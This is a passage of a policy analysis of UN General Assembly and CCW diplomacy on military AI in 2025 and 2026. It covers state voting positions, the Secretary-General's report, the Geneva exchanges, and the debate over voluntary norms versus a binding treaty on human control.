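Several governments voted for the text and then criticised it for doing too little. Mexico's delegate said the sponsors had decided what "responsible" means before member states could agree on it. Mexico abstained on a paragraph containing the term, and on another that praised exchanges it regarded as conversations among like-minded states. It saw an imbalance in which countries that already use military AI set the terms for those that do not. It also criticised the resistance to a clear reference to meaningful human control.

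Egypt criticized the text even though it belongs to the core group that works on it. It voted for every disputed paragraph, but told the committee that states should define human judgement and control clearly and not refer to them in a "thinned out manner" where human life is at stake. It also wanted the text to put the risks ahead of the opportunities instead of treating them as equal. Russia, by contrast, thinks the text exaggerates the dangers. These opposing complaints show why the sponsors would lose support by adding even a few words in either direction, though they do not prove that the current balance is right.

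Cuba supported the text as a whole but abstained on the paragraph affirming that existing law applies. It did not explain the abstention, but in remarks on cyberspace at the same meeting, it opposed pressing the idea that existing law applies and asked for new binding standards to close the gaps. This suggests that Cuba may have abstained because others could use the paragraph to argue that existing law is enough.

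The sponsors reply to these critics that firmer language would lose votes. But on 1 December 2025 the Assembly also voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons that pointed towards negotiations, and it received 164 votes, only three fewer than the text on military AI. A resolution on nuclear command systems, which demanded that humans keep control and oversight, received only 118 votes that day, with 44 abstentions. That result seems to support the sponsors, but it is a weaker comparison because many allies of nuclear-armed states avoid voting for restrictions on nuclear weapons.

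Those three were China, Poland and Türkiye, which abstained on autonomous weapons, while Belarus moved from abstention to opposition. Losing China's support would matter more than the small change in the count, because the United States and Russia are already opposed. The comparison still weakens the claim that a broad majority depends on cautious wording. Defenders of that claim can fairly reply that states had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade before that vote, while the wider subject of military AI had been on the Assembly's agenda for a year. The gap was somewhat larger in 2026, when 163 states supported the autonomous weapons resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and 171 supported the military AI resolution in committee.

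Stop Killer Robots, the campaign behind that count, wants new international law to ensure human control over the use of force. Secretary-General Guterres has also kept calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 he urged delegates from more than 120 states in Geneva to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The argument for binding law is that voluntary principles restrain only the governments that already want to comply and are the first thing an army under pressure will drop, while a treaty would at least allow other states to name a breach.

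It is less clear what such a treaty would cover beyond autonomous weapons. A ban on attacking people without human control prohibits a recognisable act. Rules for decision support would have to specify how long an officer must spend on a recommendation, or how much testing a supplier must do. Rules for logistics software might not be worth negotiating. This is the best argument for the sponsors' approach, in which states first find out where they agree and then decide which uses need law.

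The campaigners can reply that governments may use a search for common ground to postpone a decision indefinitely. The outcome of the November meeting supports their concern. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement and left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

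## What the follow-up produced and what it shows on the disputed points

In June 2025, António Guterres issued the report that resolution 79/239 had requested, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (United Nations, 2025). Thirty-one states, the European Union and 18 other bodies sent views in time for it. The 31 states were fewer than one in six UN members. Fourteen were European countries other than Russia, and Egypt was the only African state. China, Russia, India, Iran, Israel and Ukraine all replied, but the United States did not. Twelve of the 18 other bodies were civil society groups, and Microsoft was the only company. UNODA had written to governments on 12 February, which gave them two months to agree on a position before the April deadline.

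States named speed as a chief advantage of military AI, but a shortage of time for human decisions came first in the list of their concerns. Software that sorts surveillance data in minutes can give a commander a fuller picture, but it can also speed up decisions so much that nobody checks that picture. Other recurring benefits included fewer errors, better protection of civilians, and help with bomb disposal, logistics and ceasefire monitoring. Recurring risks included accidental escalation, an arms race, the spread of AI weapons to armed groups, and operators who trust opaque systems too much. States also raised less familiar points, such as dependence on outside suppliers and the use of AI to investigate civilian casualties after an attack.

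The normative proposals in the catalogue are principles more than draft rules. They include legal reviews of new weapons, testing throughout a system's life, training for operators, clear limits on what a system may do and a secure way to disable it when it is retired. None of these comes with a threshold or a method of checking compliance. States disagreed most openly about human control. Many wanted it at all times. Others called terms such as "meaningful human control" poorly defined, and one view was that the term could hamper legitimate research.

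Guterres summarised these positions in phrases such as "several States" and "the view was expressed", so the main report does not show who holds a view or how many agree. The annexed submissions are more informative. Argentina, for example, asked for guaranteed human control over critical decisions and for "verifiable safeguards", but warned against premature regulation of legitimate defensive technologies. Seven months later it abstained on the successor resolution, although many supporters shared some of its concerns about the technology.

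Guterres made recommendations, though the Assembly had not asked for any. He called the affirmation of international law in 79/239 an important baseline and said questions about how the law applies remained open. He urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision on using nuclear weapons, and encouraged states to consider regional confidence-building measures, such as sharing information to reduce mistrust. His main recommendation was that states take concrete steps at the Assembly's next session towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

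### From the report to the Geneva meeting

In Resolution 80/58 of December 2025, the General Assembly took a smaller step than Guterres had recommended. It provided for one three-day meeting, the informal exchanges, with no power to take decisions. It told UNODA to support the meeting and give the First Committee a written factual summary, which can record proposals but does not commit participants to them. Companies, academics and campaigners could take part alongside states. The sponsors also added a note on the operational use of military AI and dropped a reference to the Pact for the Future, a declaration the Assembly had adopted in September 2024.

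The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the agenda it circulated in May, listed 13 sessions. Three of them, totalling four and a half hours, covered the life cycle of military AI from pre-design to decommissioning. Normative proposals had one hour and next steps had two. One session on the first day was about what "military domain" and "responsibility" mean, 18 months after the Assembly had adopted a text that relies on both terms. The question was sensible, but the need to discuss it so late supports the complaint from Russia and Mexico that the sponsors chose their terms before states agreed on what they meant.

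*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices. States from every region attended, along with researchers, companies and campaign groups, including Privacy International. China attended, as did Russia, which submitted a working paper although it had voted against the resolution that created the meeting. The United States did not attend, so no American delegate could respond when speakers discussed the country's use of the Maven Smart System in Iran.

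India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told the meeting that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. His wording closely resembles a sentence in the 2024 REAIM Blueprint, which India had not endorsed and which the resolution's sponsors had left out of their text. The sponsors may have been more cautious than necessary on this point.

According to Klare, participants considered next steps ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, to simple exchanges of information. They did not agree on any of these, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. There was more agreement on continuing to talk. Just Security reports that most states wanted a new UN process, and that many saw an open-ended working group, which every member state can join, as the obvious form. Several states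 said such a group should have a narrow mandate and work on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

### The structured dialogue and UNIDIR's new forum

The First Committee approved the third text on 30 October 2026. The text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. That term has no settled meaning, unlike "open-ended working group", which diplomats roughly understand as a body with a chair, a programme of sessions and usually a report that members try to agree on. A government cannot tell from the name alone whether participants in a structured dialogue may adopt recommendations or how they would decide on them, and those two points matter more than the number of meetings.

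The looser term makes sense given the timing. The committee acted in October, but the parties to the CCW were not due to decide the future of their talks on autonomous weapons until November. Just Security had written in July that the sponsors could either start a new body before knowing that result or wait and lose momentum. A dialogue let them continue the discussion without committing states to a full working group.

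UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), written for the A Coruña summit, set out a road map for moving from principles to practice. The road map included structured engagement with industry and more work on capacity and trust. The paper drew partly on a tabletop exercise that compared the assurances different regions wanted from suppliers when buying military AI. On 17 June, the last day of the exchanges, UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva.

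In October the centre announced a forum on military AI for participants from every relevant sector. It also planned voluntary guidelines for companies and work on the misuse of AI by armed groups. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) found UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, vague about what the forum would do. Geiss said that all five major nuclear powers had funded the centre. If so, the United States helped pay for a UN body on military AI in the same year that it skipped the UN meeting on the subject. Washington may find the centre easier to accept because it can do research and bring people together but cannot negotiate for governments.

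### Whether military AI needs its own forum

The states that replied to Guterres disagreed about where to discuss military AI. Some considered the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts the best forum for the whole subject. Others objected that its mandate covers only autonomous weapons and that many states do not belong to the treaty. More than 60 UN members have not joined, and they can attend the Group's meetings but cannot vote.

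The argument for a single forum is that the two subjects are hard to separate in practice. In the earlier example, a program ranks buildings for an officer to strike. If the army changes one setting so that a drone attacks the first building on the list unless the officer objects within a minute, the decision support system becomes part of an autonomous weapon. If two groups of diplomats write separate standards for human control, the army could face different rules before and after the change, or choose whichever label suits it. The same few officials would also have to staff both sets of talks. Just Security warns of fatigue after a run of UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space.

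HCSS, the institute that served the REAIM commission, argues that several forums can complement one another if governments coordinate them, with some working on technical standards and others on political negotiation. The Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, in the United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (2025), takes note of 79/239 and calls for the two discussions to be complementary. But this call is in the preamble and does not ensure that the two groups of experts coordinate their work.

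The CCW decision of 21 November 2026 strengthens the case for a separate forum. It gave experts two more years to develop rules on autonomous weapons, with a target of 2028, according to an AP report in Arab News. Targeting support, intelligence software and logistics remain outside that work. Russia and Belarus prefer the Disarmament Commission, but it was not a practical alternative in 2026. The United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies, and the commission could meet only informally to discuss its working methods. Without the Assembly's track, most military AI would have had no regular place on the UN's agenda that year.

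That argument rests on a gap in coverage, and it does not establish that a separate forum will produce anything. The records of the structured dialogue would be better evidence. The second forum will achieve little for the effort if delegates mostly repeat what they tell the CCW about human control over weapons. It will be useful if they agree on something outside the CCW group's mandate, such as what an army should record about a program's recommendations and an officer's response to them. States could then combine the two subjects later, drawing on that practical work.

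### A process without the United States or a consensus rule

The Assembly can create a process by majority vote, but it cannot make the United States attend. Just Security says the current administration would almost certainly not engage directly with any UN process on military AI. It also suggests that requiring consensus for any outcome might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, since each could block a result it disliked.

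For Russia this is plausible. Its delegation told the June meeting that it did not object to a multilateral dialogue if the dialogue worked by consensus and included all the major powers. The American record suggests that a consensus rule would do much less to bring in the United States, which stayed away from the June exchanges even though no decisions could be made there and attending carried little risk. It also opposed the agenda item at the Disarmament Commission, which works by consensus. Both times it rejected UN involvement in the subject, and a veto would not change that.

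The United States has a veto in the CCW talks, but it also has other reasons to take part. It is a party to the treaty, and other members were already drafting a text there on weapons that American forces may want to use. If it left, it would give up its say over that text. A new dialogue would matter as much to Washington only if other states began to produce something that mattered to its forces or suppliers. The sponsors might therefore do more to draw the United States in by making progress without it than by offering it a veto in advance, though no example yet supports this.

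The need for consensus also affects what the participants can produce, as the weakened CCW agreement of November showed. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) describes how American and Russian diplomats reportedly spent the last 15 hours of the September talks revising the draft, and removed wording that would have required armies to operate AI weapons in a "predictable and reliable" way. The account relies on anonymous sources, but it fits what happened in November. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had advised states in August that they had a procedural alternative if the parties could not agree on a mandate by consensus.

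Some writers would bypass the UN. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that like-minded defence establishments would make more progress at defence conferences, where they could start with small practical projects instead of debating restrictions. Officials who run military programmes know which tests are feasible and what they cost. But the article concedes that it is unclear how such talks would become permanent, and the working groups under the US political declaration stopped when one government lost interest. A group of allies would also exclude the rivals with whom accidental escalation is most likely.

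How much the American absence matters depends on what the process is for. If the aim is to prevent two armies from misreading each other's automated systems, a discussion without the United States leaves out one of the armies most likely to be involved. The loss is smaller if the aim is to work out how existing law applies to a purchased targeting program, because other buyers need that answer and can use it without American agreement. Helping smaller states test what they buy does not depend on the United States either. The sponsors could therefore start with the last two tasks and keep renewing the process by majority vote. They could still require consensus for any conclusions, which would let Russia block a conclusion but not end the discussion.

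Two observations would test this reasoning. If the United States attends a structured dialogue whose rules include consensus, the decision-making rule was a bigger obstacle than the 2026 record suggests. If none of the states that attend without the United States changes anything at home, such as its purchasing contracts or legal reviews, the lack of universal participation was probably not the main problem.

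### Voluntary norms and binding rules

In their replies to Guterres, some states preferred a legally binding framework, while others saw no need for new law at present. A third position was that voluntary norms could later become the basis of legal commitments. Several states rejected norms of "responsible" use because the concept lacked general agreement. The sponsors can therefore lose support over voluntary norms as well as over a treaty.

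The talks on autonomous weapons are the closest test of whether voluntary norms lead to law, and the result so far is discouraging. Seven years after the CCW group agreed on its non-binding principles, the treaty's members gave the experts a date for drafting rules but, as CNA reported, did not settle whether those rules would be binding. That fits the campaigners' complaint about delay.

The evidence that the principles caused binding rules to fail is limited, because nobody knows what would have happened without the principles. Russia and the United States opposed binding rules in 2026 and might have opposed an earlier demand for a treaty too. States may have settled for the principles after binding rules had failed. The talks also required consensus, whereas a majority in the Assembly could more easily turn voluntary norms into a negotiating mandate, though the resulting treaty would bind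 only the states that joined it.

REAIM's documents became more practical between 2023 and 2026, while support for them fell. A government that will not endorse audit trails as a recommendation is unlikely to accept them as a legal duty, so detailed voluntary texts may at least show early where a treaty would fail. The guidelines that UNIDIR is preparing for companies could provide similar information about industry. Firms that decline to state publicly how they test a targeting system would probably lobby against a law requiring them to do so.

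Voluntary norms are also useful whether or not binding law follows. An army can write a minimum review time into its own procedures next month, while a treaty might take ten years. The army may drop the rule under pressure, as supporters of binding law warn. Voluntary standards also suit matters such as software testing, where engineers will need to revise the rules often.

The CCW talks up to 2028 should provide evidence on whether voluntary norms prepare the way for law or substitute for it. The 2019 principles will have prepared the way if negotiators carry their wording into binding articles, and will have served as a substitute if opponents cite them as proof that law is unnecessary. For military AI more widely, the useful evidence is how often a legal review has stopped a purchase and whether commanders kept to their own limits under pressure. Defence ministries hold this evidence,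 and governments publish little of it. Of the measures raised in June, a regular exchange of information would do the most to reveal it, and would not need a treaty.
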